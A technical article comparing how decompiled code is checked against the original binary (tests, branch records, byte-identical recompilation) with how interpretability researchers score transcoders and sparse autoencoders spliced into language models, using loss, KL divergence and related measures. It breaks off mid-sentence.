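The harness runs the program on its seed inputs and records how often each conditional statement executes and how often its condition is true or false. It compares this record with one from a reference run, in which the replacement is a copy of the function compiled from the original source. Because both runs use a substituted function, any side effects of the substitution should appear in both. An interpretability researcher can make a similar check by splicing a layer's own output back into a model, which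 should leave the predictions unchanged.

Gao and colleagues count a function as correct if the two records are identical. Each rate below is a share of all the functions tested, averaged over five optimization settings.

| Decompiler | Recompiles (%) | Same branch record (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hex-Rays | 58.3 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4o, refining Hex-Rays output | 55.9 | 34.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3, refining Hex-Rays output | 55.3 | 32.9 |
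| Ghidra | 41.3 | 27.8 |
| GPT-4o mini, refining Hex-Rays output | 58.2 | 25.4 |
| LLM4Decompile | 26.4 | 16.4 |

The table shows that recompilability can be a poor guide to behaviour. Hex-Rays and GPT-4o mini produced code that recompiled almost equally often, but about 72% of the recompiled Hex-Rays functions preserved the branch record, against about 44% for GPT-4o mini. In one case, GPT-4o mini changed a call to `xmlSAX2ErrMemory()` into a call to `handle_xml_memory_error()`. The new name is more readable, but no such function exists. The compiler only issued a warning, because a shared library may refer to functions that other files will supply, and the program failed when it ran. The language models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, so these results don't show what current ones can do.

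The branch record measures behaviour only indirectly. If a decompiled function returns 7 instead of 8, and the program prints the number without branching on it, every later branch could still go the same way and the wrong output would pass. Gao and colleagues suggest that their harness could also compare printed output and local variables. In a spliced language model, researchers usually measure the change in the final predictions directly, so an error that affects the output will at least affect the score.

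### What happens when the whole program is decompiled

In May 2026, *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* presented DeBench, which tests whole programs instead of single functions. Its 240 small test functions cover eight categories, including control flow, memory operations, system calls and object-oriented C++. The researchers put each category in its own source file and compiled every file with two compilers, at five optimization settings, with and without debug symbols, and for four processor architectures. This gave 8 × 2 × 5 × 2 × 4 = 640 binaries.

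They decompiled all 640 with IDA, Ghidra, RetDec, angr and BinaryAI. Little of this output builds unaided, so they gave three language models (GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5-Plus and MiniMax-M2.5) up to 50 rounds each to fix compiler and linker errors. Most successes came early, and a limit of 30 rounds would have changed the outcome for fewer than 2% of the tasks. Qwen3.5-Plus rebuilt 62.8% of the decompiled programs, GLM-4.7 60.8% and MiniMax-M2.5 35.8%.

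Each binary contains a driver that calls the test functions and prints their results. The researchers ran the original and rebuilt binaries under Frida, a tool that can record what a program does as it runs. If every line of printed results matched in value and order, the outcome was exact. If only some matched, it was partial. The remaining programs either failed or produced nothing that the researchers could compare. These are the results for programs repaired by GLM-4.7:

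| Decompiler | Rebuilt, of 640 | Exact | Partial | Failed | Nothing to compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDA | 445 | 15 | 117 | 310 | 3 |
| Ghidra | 470 | 5 | 102 | 362 | 1 |
| BinaryAI | 385 | 1 | 56 | 300 | 28 |
| RetDec | 339 | 0 | 5 | 334 | 0 |
| angr | 306 | 3 | 25 | 274 | 4 |
| Total | 1,945 | 24 | 305 | 1,580 | 36 |

The best pair overall was IDA with Qwen3.5-Plus. It rebuilt 470 of the 640 binaries (about 73%), but only 22.3% matched the original's output exactly or partially. The paper describes the 22.3% as a share of the rebuilt programs, but its other figures are consistent only with a share of all 640 binaries. On that reading, about 30% of the rebuilt programs reproduced at least some of the original's output.

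The abstract also reports an exact-match rate of 1.2% for the best pair. In the detailed results for GLM-4.7, however, 1.2% is the rate for all five decompilers combined (24 of 1,945 rebuilt programs). IDA's rate with that model was 3.4%, so exact matches are rare by either figure.

Part of the reason is that an exact match requires everything in a binary to work. Each source file contains 30 test functions on average. If each function had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, all 30 would be right only about 4% of the time. DeBench's exact-match rate is therefore much stricter than a function-level score on HumanEval. A partial match can mean only one result was right.

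Agreement was much higher for individual calls. Frida recorded usable function calls in 1,203 of the 1,945 rebuilt programs, and inputs and outputs matched for 78.5% of the functions it could compare. For angr, the figure was 91.3%, even though only 28 of its 306 rebuilt programs gave an exact or partial match. This comparison covers only calls that the rebuilt program still makes and that the researchers can match to a call in the original. A program that crashes early may therefore score well, because its few calls before the crash can be correct and the calls it never reaches aren't counted.

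The decompiler mattered more than the repair model. With Qwen3.5-Plus as the repair model, exact and partial matches ranged from 1.1% for RetDec to 22.3% for IDA. With IDA as the decompiler, they ranged from 13.9% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 22.3% for Qwen3.5-Plus. The researchers conclude that better decompilers would help more than better repair models. Their results support this for the five decompilers and three models they compared, but a repair model that also received failed tests, as in AutoDecompiler, might narrow the gap.

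Surprisingly, optimized programs matched more often. The rate of exact or partial matches was 8.6% at `-O0`, while for `-O3` the paper gives 24.8% in one place and 16.0% in another. Gao and colleagues found the opposite with Hex-Rays, whose rate of identical branch records fell from 52.3% at `-O0` to 36.1% at `-O3`. One possible reason is that DeBench's drivers call the test functions with fixed inputs. If a driver and its functions are in the same file, an optimizing compiler can compute some results in advance, so the decompiler only has to copy a constant. Gao and colleagues compiled their functions separately and turned off inlining.

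DeBench examined 60 failed programs, 12 from each decompiler, to find out why they failed. Wrongly recovered types were the most common cause. Object-oriented C++ was the worst category, and every rebuilt program in it failed. C++ programs often look up which function to call in a table of addresses, and the decompilers did not reconstruct these tables. Some rebuilt programs jumped to the wrong place or crashed at the first such call.

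### A readable function with the wrong types

One of DeBench's test functions, `nested_if_deep`, shows how a type error can survive both compilation and a reasonable-looking set of tests. The function takes five signed integers, checks in turn whether each is greater than zero, and returns the position of the first that is not. A function with this behaviour could look like this:

```c
int nested_if_deep(int a, int b, int c, int d, int e) {
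    if (a > 0) {
        if (b > 0) {
            if (c > 0) {
                if (d > 0) {
                    if (e > 0) return 5;
                    return 4;
                }
                return 3;
            }
            return 2;
        }
        return 1;
    }
    return 0;
}
```

Angr turned the nested conditions into a chain of `if` and `else if` statements, which is arguably easier to read than the original. But it declared all five parameters as `unsigned int`, which cannot hold negative numbers. The 32 bits that represent −1 as a signed integer represent 4,294,967,295 as an unsigned one, so the check `a > 0` succeeds for −1 in angr's version when it should fail.

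Ghidra's version was ugly but correct. It kept the signed types, but it added an extra variable, changed a value in the middle of a condition, and wrote the last check as `return (0 < e) + 4`. In C, a true comparison has the value 1 and a false one 0, so this line returns 5 if `e` is positive and 4 if it is not.

Both versions compiled after repair. If the types are the only fault in angr's version, the three functions behave as follows:

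| Inputs a, b, c, d, e | Original | Ghidra | angr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| −1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 1, 1, −3, 0, 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Both decompiled versions would pass a test set made up of the six rows without negative numbers. That set would look thorough, because it makes every condition evaluate to both true and false and produces every possible return value. Adding more tests with only zeros and positive numbers would not help, because signed and unsigned comparisons with zero give the same result for those numbers.

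DeBench's driver includes negative inputs, so angr's version failed and Ghidra's matched exactly. A single random test using five integers drawn uniformly from the full 32-bit range would also expose the error about 97% of the time. All five integers would be positive only about one time in 32, and in nearly every other case the original would return a number below 5 while angr's version would return 5.

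## Byte-identical recompilation

Comparing machine code avoids the problem of untested inputs. If recompiling the decompiled source produces exactly the bytes of the original, the two are the same program, and nobody has to run either of them. With $b$ for the original binary, $d$ for the decompiled source and $C$ for the compiler with its settings,

$$C(d) = b \;\Rightarrow\; \forall x,\; \mathrm{run}(C(d), x) = \mathrm{run}(b, x).$$

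A byte-identical binary gives the processor the same instructions and data as the original, so it behaves the same on every input $x$, provided the environment is also the same, including the operating system and any libraries loaded at run time. It also has the same bugs and vulnerabilities. In *Decomperson*, Burk, Pagani and colleagues (2022) call decompiled code perfect if compiling it with the original's compiler and options produces exactly the same assembly. Comparing the two assembly listings is enough to prove this, while unit tests also need a measure of how many paths through the code they cover.

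Equivalent programs often have different machine code, so a mismatch between the recompiled and original bytes doesn't show that the decompiled source is wrong.

### What has to match

A match normally requires the original compiler, with the right version and settings. *How Ocarina of Time was decompiled* (Engler, 2021) describes how a project to rebuild the Nintendo 64 game identified them. An empty function was enough to distinguish GCC from IDO, a discontinued Silicon Graphics compiler. GCC's version only returns, while IDO's also stores the unused argument in memory. Most of the game was compiled with IDO 7.1 at `-O2`, but parts of a system library used IDO 5.3 or `-O1`, and some files needed other flags. IDO ran only on Silicon Graphics workstations, so the project first used an emulator, then translated the compiler's machine code into C that could be compiled for ordinary computers.

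Byte comparison is useless if the recompiling compiler differs from the one that produced the original binary. *Decaf* normally recompiles with GCC, which produced the binaries it decompiles. With Clang instead, it reports no byte matches, although 70.5% of the decompiled functions from one set still passed the tests.

Addresses also complicate the comparison, because they depend on where the linker puts the rest of the program. Studies of single functions therefore have to discount them. *Decaf* treats every byte the linker has yet to fill in as a wildcard, so a function that calls the wrong helper could still count as a match. Burk and colleagues' tool replaces addresses with function and variable names where it can, which would expose the wrong call. Only a comparison of the complete linked files covers code, data and addresses together.

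### Searching for source that matches

In *Evolving Byte-Equivalent Decompilation from "Big Code"*, Schulte, Ruchti and colleagues use byte comparison to guide a search. Their system, BED, starts with a population of candidate programs. It builds some from human-written functions whose compiled code resembles the target, and can take others from an existing decompiler. The database used in the experiments held 688 solutions to Project Euler, a collection of programming puzzles.

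BED compiles each candidate, tries to repair any that fail, and compares their instructions with the target's. It then makes new candidates by changing statements, inserting fragments from the database and combining parts of two programs. It makes most changes at statements whose compiled code does not yet match. Each instruction in the target counts as a separate test, so a candidate that matches a stretch no other candidate matches is likely to survive, even if the rest of it is poor. BED can also recover constants that no longer appear in the compiled code. For example, a compiler may turn `12*i` into two additions and a shift, and BED determines that together they multiply by 12.

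The search stops at a full match or after 131,072 evaluations. Schulte and colleagues tried it on 19 small C programs, using Clang with known settings. Hex-Rays output was a usable starting point for only 17 of them. The last column is calculated from the published results for each program.

| Starting population | Optimization | Full matches | Instructions matched, all programs (%) | Instructions matched, programs without a full match (%) |
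|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database only | `-O0` | 3 of 19 | 84.6 | 81.7 |
| Database only | `-O2` | 3 of 19 | 77.9 | 73.7 |
| Database and Hex-Rays | `-O0` | 4 of 17 | 92.0 | 89.5 |
| Database and Hex-Rays | `-O2` | 10 of 17 | 97.2 | 93.1 |

Across both optimization levels, BED fully matched four programs without Hex-Rays and ten with it. In six of those ten, the optimized run began with a full match already in the population, so the search contributed nothing. Schulte and colleagues write that BED typically matched 81.23% of instructions in programs it could not match fully, and up to 97.15% with help from Hex-Rays, but both figures are averages that include the full matches. Excluding the full matches lowers the averages to about 78% and 93%.

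A decompiled program can match a high percentage of the original's instructions and still behave incorrectly. One test program prints each of its command-line arguments, but in BED's version the loop prints `*argv`, the program's own name, every time. BED's optimized runs on this program matched 98.3% and 99.2% of instructions. BED does mark the source lines whose compiled code fails to match, so an analyst would at least know where to look.

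### Tests and bytes on the same functions

*Decaf* reports test results and byte matches for the same functions. A language model rewrites Ghidra's output up to 32 times, and the system recompiles every version. It returns an exact match if it finds one, and otherwise the version that a second model rates most likely to be equivalent. These are the results for functions from real projects, with names stripped from the binaries:

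| Method | Pass tests, `-O0` (%) | Match bytes, `-O0` (%) | Pass tests, `-O2` (%) | Match bytes, `-O2` (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra, with missing declarations added | 83.1 | 17.2 | 80.3 | 40.8 |
| Decaf, one attempt | 68.1 | 24.6 | 59.1 | 38.0 |
| Decaf, best of 32 | 87.3 | 56.8 | 83.9 | 70.9 |

Ghidra's code passed the tests almost as often as Decaf's best versions but matched far less often. Much of it presumably behaves correctly but compiles differently. For Decaf at `-O2`, the pass rate exceeds the match rate by 13 points. Some functions in that gap may be correct, and others may fail on inputs that the tests leave out. Decaf's developers acknowledge this risk.

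Decaf's match rate was higher for optimized code. Schulte and colleagues suggest this is likely because optimization removes many differences between ways of writing the same program, so more source texts compile to the same bytes.

Byte comparison also works where tests cannot run. In another set of functions, stripping had removed the names of the functions they call, and the test harness could not link the decompiled code. Decaf still found byte matches for 51.8% of these functions at `-O0` and 46.7% at `-O2`. But because of the wildcards, these matches don't confirm which functions the code calls.

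Without a full match, byte similarity is only a rough guide to correctness. Choosing the version closest to the original's bytes raised Decaf's pass rate at `-O2` from 59.1% to 81.1%. But in one example, two versions were equally far from the original in bytes, and only one was correct.

### Matching by hand

With enough patience, people can also write source code that recompiles to a byte-identical binary. In November 2020, Burk and colleagues ran a 24-hour competition with 23 programs in C, C++, Go, Rust and Swift. Participants edited source code in a tool that recompiled it and showed how its assembly differed from the target. They made 35,530 submissions, of which 8,400 passed all the unit tests. Counting each team once per program, they produced 329 perfect solutions.

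The only program that nobody matched byte for byte was written in Go. The top two teams both passed all its tests, but one had handled a record slightly differently from the original, which changed how the compiler used registers. The other had used ordinary floating-point numbers where the original used complex numbers. Burk and colleagues describe trying to match the original as "fighting with the compiler", because someone who fully understands a function may still need many attempts to match it.

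Game enthusiasts have achieved byte-identical recompilation of whole programs. The *Super Mario 64* decompilation project builds four versions of the game. By default, the build process checks its output against the original's SHA-1 hash, a short fingerprint that two different files are extremely unlikely to share by accident. The project does not include all of the game's assets, so anyone building it has to extract them from an existing copy.

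A build can match the original's hash before any of its code has been decompiled. According to Engler, the *Ocarina of Time* project started each file with the original assembly and replaced it with C one function at a time. The file could match at every stage. A full match therefore shows that the program behaves like the original, but someone still has to check how much of it is readable source.

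### Many sources, one binary

Even when all the source is in C, it may differ from what the original programmer wrote. Consider these two functions:

```c
struct account { int balance; int limit; };

int credit_left(const struct account *a) {
    return a->limit - a->balance;
}

int interval_length(const int *ends) {
    return ends[1] - ends[0];
}
```

An optimizing compiler for 64-bit x86 processors will typically turn both into the same three instructions:

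```
mov eax, [rdi+4]     8B 47 04
sub eax, [rdi]       2B 07
ret                  C3
```

The instructions load the integer four bytes past the address in the argument, subtract the integer at that address, and return. The six bytes don't show whether the integers belong to a record or an array, or whether they measure money or distance. A decompiler that named this function `interval_length` in a banking program would still match every byte, but the name would mislead readers. Similarly, the *Super Mario 64* decompilation already reproduces the original game, although its code and data are still being named.

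A match confirms only those aspects of a type that affect the machine code. In `nested_if_deep`, comparing bytes would have exposed angr's unsigned parameters without any test, since a compiler normally uses different jump instructions for signed and unsigned comparisons. But BED matched a Project Euler program exactly even though it declared two variables as `long int` instead of `int`, because both types take four bytes on the 32-bit target.

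A byte-identical decompilation can also lose the structure of the original source code. BED's version of the program that prints its arguments has four separate print statements where the original has a loop over an array of state names. Schulte and colleagues report that the two forms compile to the same bytes with optimization, but not without it.

Trying to match the original bytes can make source code less natural. Engler lists changes that affect IDO's output without changing what a program does, such as adding temporary variables or wrapping statements in `if (1) { ... }`, a condition that is always true. A tool that tries random edits found that the `if (1)` wrapper helped match one function in *Ocarina of Time*, though the original programmers may never have written it.

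### Source that depends on one compiler

The C standard leaves some operations undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. A compiler may translate these in any way, so the same source can behave differently under another compiler. A byte match therefore guarantees the behaviour of the matching build, but not of other builds from the same source.

The project that rebuilds *Majora's Mask*, another Nintendo 64 game, found several such cases when testing its source with GCC. zeldaret's *Provide AVOID_UB for some bugs found in GCC compiler testing*, a change to the project's code from January 2025, describes a text-decoding function that goes past the end of the array `digits` and accesses the variable `numLines`, which IDO places directly after it. If a compiler arranged the variables differently, the function would access other memory. The change adds an option that keeps the two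 variables in the same order.

Another bug in the same game involves an array of six animations. One cutscene tries to use a seventh, so the program reads whatever comes next in memory. In the original, this is padding filled with zeros, and zero stands for the idle animation. Adding the idle animation as a seventh entry produces the same bytes, so the binary doesn't show whether the original array had six entries or seven. The developers concluded that it had six from the later Nintendo 3DS remake, which orders the data differently.

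Matching source can also break when someone edits it. An edit may move code and data to new addresses, and code that relied on the old addresses then reads the wrong data. For *Mario Kart 64*, n64decomp's *Shiftability fix and documentation* provides a build option that avoids undefined behaviour so that people can edit the source safely. Anyone who ports or modifies a game therefore needs to test it again, even after a perfect match.

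### Why a transcoder cannot match byte for byte

A byte comparison needs a fixed procedure that turns the readable form back into the original form. A compiler does this for programs, but no such procedure turns a transcoder back into the MLP layer it imitates. The transcoder is usually much wider than the layer, so their weight matrices differ in size and cannot be identical.

Comparing weights would be a poor test even between two layers of the same size. Reordering a layer's neurons, along with the matching rows and columns of its weight matrices, changes the stored numbers but not the function the layer computes, apart from tiny rounding differences. An exact copy of the weights would pass the test but be no easier to read than the original.

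Researchers therefore have to compare what the layers or models compute. Even when Ameisen and colleagues correct a replacement model to match the original's output exactly, the match holds for only one prompt.

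## How a spliced replacement is scored

To test how well a transcoder imitates an MLP layer, researchers run the language model on ordinary text twice, once unchanged and once with the transcoder in place of the layer. This resembles linking one decompiled function into its original program, except that the results compared are probabilities.

### Splicing one layer

Suppose a transcoder imitates the MLP layer at layer 6. The first pass is an ordinary one, and the researcher records the model's predictions at every token. In the second pass, the model runs unchanged until it reaches that MLP layer. The researcher then gives the layer's input to the transcoder and adds the transcoder's output to the residual stream, where the MLP layer would have added its own. In the earlier notation, $h_6 = h'_6 + \mathrm{MLP}_6(h'_6)$ becomes

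$$\hat h_6 = h'_6 + \mathrm{TC}_6(h'_6).$$

The later layers keep their original weights and process the changed vectors. The model then outputs next-token probabilities, which the researcher compares with those from the first pass. The splice applies at every token of the text, and an error at one token can also affect the predictions at the tokens after it through the later attention layers.

Nothing before the splice has changed, so the transcoder receives exactly what the MLP layer would have received. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) calls this the single-layer protocol. If researchers replace several layers, the later transcoders may receive vectors that the earlier ones have distorted.

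A researcher still has to take the input from the right place. In Pythia models, for example, the MLP layer takes its input from the residual stream before the attention layer, not after it. For *Gemma Scope*, a collection of interpretability tools for Google's open Gemma 2 models, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained transcoders on vectors taken just after a normalization step. They had first merged that step's learned scaling factors into the MLP weights, so they published code that loads the model with the same change. Without it, a transcoder would receive wrongly scaled inputs.

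### Cross-entropy increase and loss recovered

The most common score uses the model's cross-entropy loss on the text. For a text with $N$ predictions,

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The exponential of the loss, $e^L$, is the model's perplexity. A perplexity of 12 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

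The cross-entropy increase is $\Delta L = L_{\text{spliced}} - L_{\text{original}}$, and the splice multiplies perplexity by $e^{\Delta L}$. The increase alone does not show how much the layer mattered in the first place. A transcoder for a nearly useless layer could output anything harmless and score well. Researchers therefore also measure the loss with the layer removed, and calculate

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

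A value of 1 means the spliced model predicts the text as well as the original, and 0 means using the transcoder is no better than removing the layer.

Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues (2025), in *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models*, report the three losses for a model with all its MLP layers replaced. The model is a version of Pythia-410M that predicts a cell's type from a ranked list of its genes. On held-out data from heart cells, its loss was 2.48 originally, 4.63 with transcoders and 12.67 without MLP layers:

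$$\frac{12.67 - 4.63}{12.67 - 2.48} = \frac{8.04}{10.19} \approx 0.79.$$

The transcoders recovered 79% of the loss, but splicing them in still raised the loss by 2.15. Hosokawa and colleagues give no unit. If the loss is in nats, as is usual, perplexity rose from 12 to 103, a factor of about 8.6.

The 79% depends heavily on how badly the model does without its MLP layers. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so giving them all the same probability would produce a loss of $\ln 50{,}000 \approx 10.8$ nats. The model without MLP layers has a higher loss than that. With uniform guessing as the baseline, the same transcoders would recover about 74%, and a baseline that used each token's frequency would lower the figure further.

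These transcoders were trained on only 60 million tokens, so their score is not a good guide to what transcoders can achieve. Hosokawa and colleagues conclude that the transcoders capture a significant part of what the MLP layers do. That is fair compared with removing the MLP layers entirely, but the spliced model's perplexity is still more than eight times higher than the original's, which makes it a poor substitute.

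Loss recovered can also make a small error look large. If removing one layer raises the loss from 3.00 to 3.20 nats, and putting a transcoder in its place lowers it to 3.05, loss recovered is 75%. That is lower than in the single-cell model, although perplexity is only 5% higher than in the original model. Judging a splice therefore requires both loss recovered and the increase in perplexity.

Papers also differ in how they remove a layer. Hosokawa and colleagues took the MLP layers out, while Dunefsky and colleagues replaced a layer's output with its average over the dataset. Later layers may rely on the constant part of that output, so taking the layer out will often do more damage and make the same transcoder look better. Comparing the transcoder with a rival method would be a more demanding test. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds one from the layer's own neurons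 by keeping only the most active ones at each token and, in some versions, correcting the result with a learned linear map. If a transcoder does no better than this at the same sparsity, its thousands of new features have not improved the imitation.

### KL divergence and top-1 agreement

Cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next. A replacement could give that token the right probability and get all the others wrong. KL divergence compares the two models' full distributions. If the original gives token $v$ the probability $p(v)$ and the replacement gives it $q(v)$, then at one position

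$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

This measure is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and researchers average it over all positions. Top-1 agreement, a simpler measure, is the share of positions at which both models rank the same token first.

Suppose a certain phrase is always followed by token A or token B, each half the time. The original gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1, and the replacement does the reverse. Both models have an expected loss of $-\tfrac12\ln 0.9 - \tfrac12\ln 0.1 \approx 1.20$ nats. The cross-entropy increase is zero and loss recovered is 100%, even though the models make opposite predictions. The KL divergence is $0.9\ln 9 - 0.1\ln 9 \approx 1.76$ nats, and top-1 agreement is zero.

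The table adds two other possible replacements for the same original.

| Replacement's probabilities for A and B | Expected loss (nats) | Change in loss | KL divergence | Same top token? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 (identical to the original) | 1.20 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 1.20 | 0 | 1.76 | No |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.71 | −0.49 | 0.23 | Yes |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 2.31 | +1.10 | 0.14 | Yes |

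The replacement in the third row predicts the text better than the original does because it is closer to the true odds, but it is still an inaccurate copy. The replacement in the last row is closer to the original by KL divergence, though its loss is almost twice as high.

These differences come from how the scores weight each token. If $r(v)$ is how often token $v$ really follows, the expected increase in cross-entropy is

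$$\sum_v r(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

which is the formula for KL divergence with $r(v)$ in place of $p(v)$. The two scores are therefore equal when the original's probabilities match the true frequencies. In the single-cell model they were fairly close, with a loss increase of 2.15 and a mean KL divergence of 2.41. Equal loss with very different predictions, as in the second row, requires an original that is badly wrong about the odds. A well-trained model should rarely be so wrong about a common phrase, but over a whole text, improvements at some tokens can also cancel losses at others.

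KL divergence does not depend on which token actually came next, so it does not measure whether the replacement predicts better or worse than the original. This is arguably an advantage for interpretability, since a replacement model should also reproduce the original's mistakes.

KL divergence also treats the two models differently. If the replacement gives a probability of 5% to a token that the original gives almost none, and scales down all the others in proportion, the divergence is only about 0.05 nats, however absurd the token. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026), which studies models compressed by storing their numbers less precisely, notes that the full sum includes many tokens the model would never produce, and describes a version restricted to the original's most likely tokens. This version also saves storage, because a full distribution for one recent model takes about 485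 kilobytes per position and the top 60 tokens take 480 bytes. But if the compressed model's own list leaves out one of the original's likely tokens, that token's probability counts as zero and the divergence becomes infinite unless researchers correct for it.

Top-1 agreement doesn't measure how confident the models are. In the table, the last replacement gets a perfect score even though it cuts B's probability to a tenth of its original value. Top-1 agreement also counts a small change near a tie as a full disagreement. If the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the replacement swaps them, the top token changes even though the KL divergence is less than 0.001 nats. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) found a related pattern after replacing a model's last step, which turns the final vector into token scores. The replacement was more likely to keep the original's top token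 when that token had a large lead over the runner-up.

### What an average hides

These scores are usually averages over many tokens. Lieberum and colleagues used 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens and left out special tokens, such as those that mark the start of a text. Most of Gemma Scope consists of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which resemble transcoders but learn to reproduce their own input. When the researchers repeated the splice on different kinds of text, the loss increased least on mathematics problems, perhaps because these are so formulaic. It increased most on multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament, and the researchers suspect this is because the training data was mostly English.

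In some of their tests on a chat model, splicing in an SAE lowered the loss on the users' messages. They suggest that chat training rewards good answers rather than good predictions of what users will type, so a splice could improve those predictions by accident. A drop in cross-entropy is therefore not evidence of a perfect copy.

### Reconstruction error and its effect on predictions

A researcher can also score a transcoder by its reconstruction error, without running the rest of the model. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) divides this error by the error from always guessing the average output $\bar y$:

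$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-\hat y\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-\bar y\|^2}.$$

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* calls this a measure of reconstruction, and calls KL divergence and top-1 agreement measures of replacement. It argues for measuring replacement because a replacement model should be able to explain the original's behaviour on its own.

FVU counts an error the same whether the later layers depend on that part of the output or ignore it. In Gemma Scope, FVU was roughly the same for SAEs on the residual stream as for SAEs on the outputs of attention and MLP layers, but splicing in the residual-stream SAEs raised the loss more. Lieberum and colleagues think this is probably because each layer contributes only a small part of the residual stream. Even a large error in one layer's output is then a small error in what the later layers read.

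The loss can also stay almost unchanged when FVU gets worse. When spliced into the chat version of Gemma 2, SAEs trained on the base version raised the loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat version, but their FVU was noticeably worse. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that chat training adds some features with little effect on next-token prediction. If so, someone studying chat behaviour could lose those features without seeing much change in the loss.

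### How much training a splice undoes

It is hard to say whether a loss increase of 0.1 nats is large. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) expresses the damage in terms of training. Pythia's developers released checkpoints, which are copies of each model from different points in its training, and Paulo and Belrose looked for the checkpoint with the same loss as their spliced model.

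In one test, a transcoder with 32,768 features, 32 of them active at each token, replaced the MLP in the sixth layer of Pythia 160M. Splicing in this one transcoder raised the model's loss to that of a checkpoint trained on 25% of the data. An SAE on the residual stream at the same layer raised the loss further, to that of a checkpoint trained on about 10%. Both percentages are rough because the checkpoints' loss on these prompts did not fall steadily during training.

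The measure makes small increases in loss look large. Loss typically falls fast early in training and slowly later, so a slight rise can match the loss of a checkpoint trained on much less data. The spliced model may also behave differently from the checkpoint it matches, since models with equal loss can make different predictions. Still, the transcoder did poorly. Setting the MLP layer's output to zero took the model back to roughly the 10–15% checkpoint, and the model with the transcoder was closer to that point, measured in training data, than to the original model.

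Paulo and Belrose also used splicing to test the descriptions that people or language models attach to features. An ordinary splice uses the features' computed activations, so its score would be the same if every description were wrong. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write a one-sentence description of each feature, then had another, Llama 3 8B, predict from the description and the text how active the feature would be. They spliced in these predicted activations instead of the computed ones.

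With every feature simulated in this way, the loss was about as high as with the layer's output set to zero. Even this result required rescaling the predictions to match each feature's usual range. The main problem was false alarms. Only 32 features should be active, and predictions that were right for 99% of inactive features would still activate more than 300 by mistake. The actual predictions were right for about 80% of inactive features. A newer language model might write better explanations or make better predictions. A good splice score alone, however, doesn't measure how good the labels are.

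### From the first transcoders to Gemma Scope 2

Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs on 3.2 million tokens of web text. At equal L0, the transcoders' loss was as low as the SAEs' or lower in GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, and the gap seemed to widen in the larger models. The SAEs, which were trained on MLP layers' outputs, might seem to have the easier task because they receive the true output and only have to pass it through a sparse bottleneck, but they need the original MLP layer to run first.

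One transcoder for Pythia-410M had a loss of 3.35 nats with 44 active features per token, and an SAE had a loss of 3.36 nats with 48. The researchers chose these two for their similar scores before comparing how interpretable their features were, so the similarity does not show that the methods are equally good. They also acknowledge that they tuned the learning rate only for transcoders, and that better settings might have put the SAEs ahead.

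Gemma Scope reported the opposite result for Gemma 2 2B, where transcoders raised the loss more than SAEs on the MLP outputs did at the same L0. Lieberum and colleagues could not say why. Transcoders might work less well on larger models or on Gemma's kind of MLP layer, newer training methods might help SAEs more, or one of the two teams might have made a mistake in its code.

One response was to give the transcoder a second route from input to output. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) adds a linear skip connection:

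$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2,$$

where TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The paper reports a better approximation of the MLP layer with equally interpretable features. According to *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025), the skip connection makes up for the cases in which transcoders reconstruct less accurately than SAEs. But $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ is not made of sparse features, so part of the improved score comes from a component that nobody has yet explained. Paulo and Belrose's transcoder had a skip connection too, and one splice still cost it three quarters of the training data by their measure.

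Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. It includes skip transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters, and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for the two smallest. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) name loss increase and FVU as their main measures of accuracy, but for transcoders and CLTs they report only FVU, which improved with skip connections. The paper therefore does not settle whether transcoders still raise loss more than SAEs do, though anyone can download the weights and run the splice. McDougall and colleagues also write that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of quality.

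*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that splicing in an SAE increases loss by between 0.08 nats (in GPT-2 and Gemma-2-9B) and 0.24 nats (in Pythia-6.9B), which raises perplexity by about 8% and 27% respectively. The researchers then let the direction in which the activations vary most bypass the SAE. This cut the loss increase by 44% in Qwen-2.5-7B, from 0.115 to 0.065 nats, but changed it by only 3% in Gemma-2-9B. The original loss increases did not show how much of the damage in each model came from that one direction.

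Some developers now train directly on the final predictions. After ordinary training, McDougall and colleagues finetuned a few of their models on a mixture of squared reconstruction error (MSE) and KL divergence:

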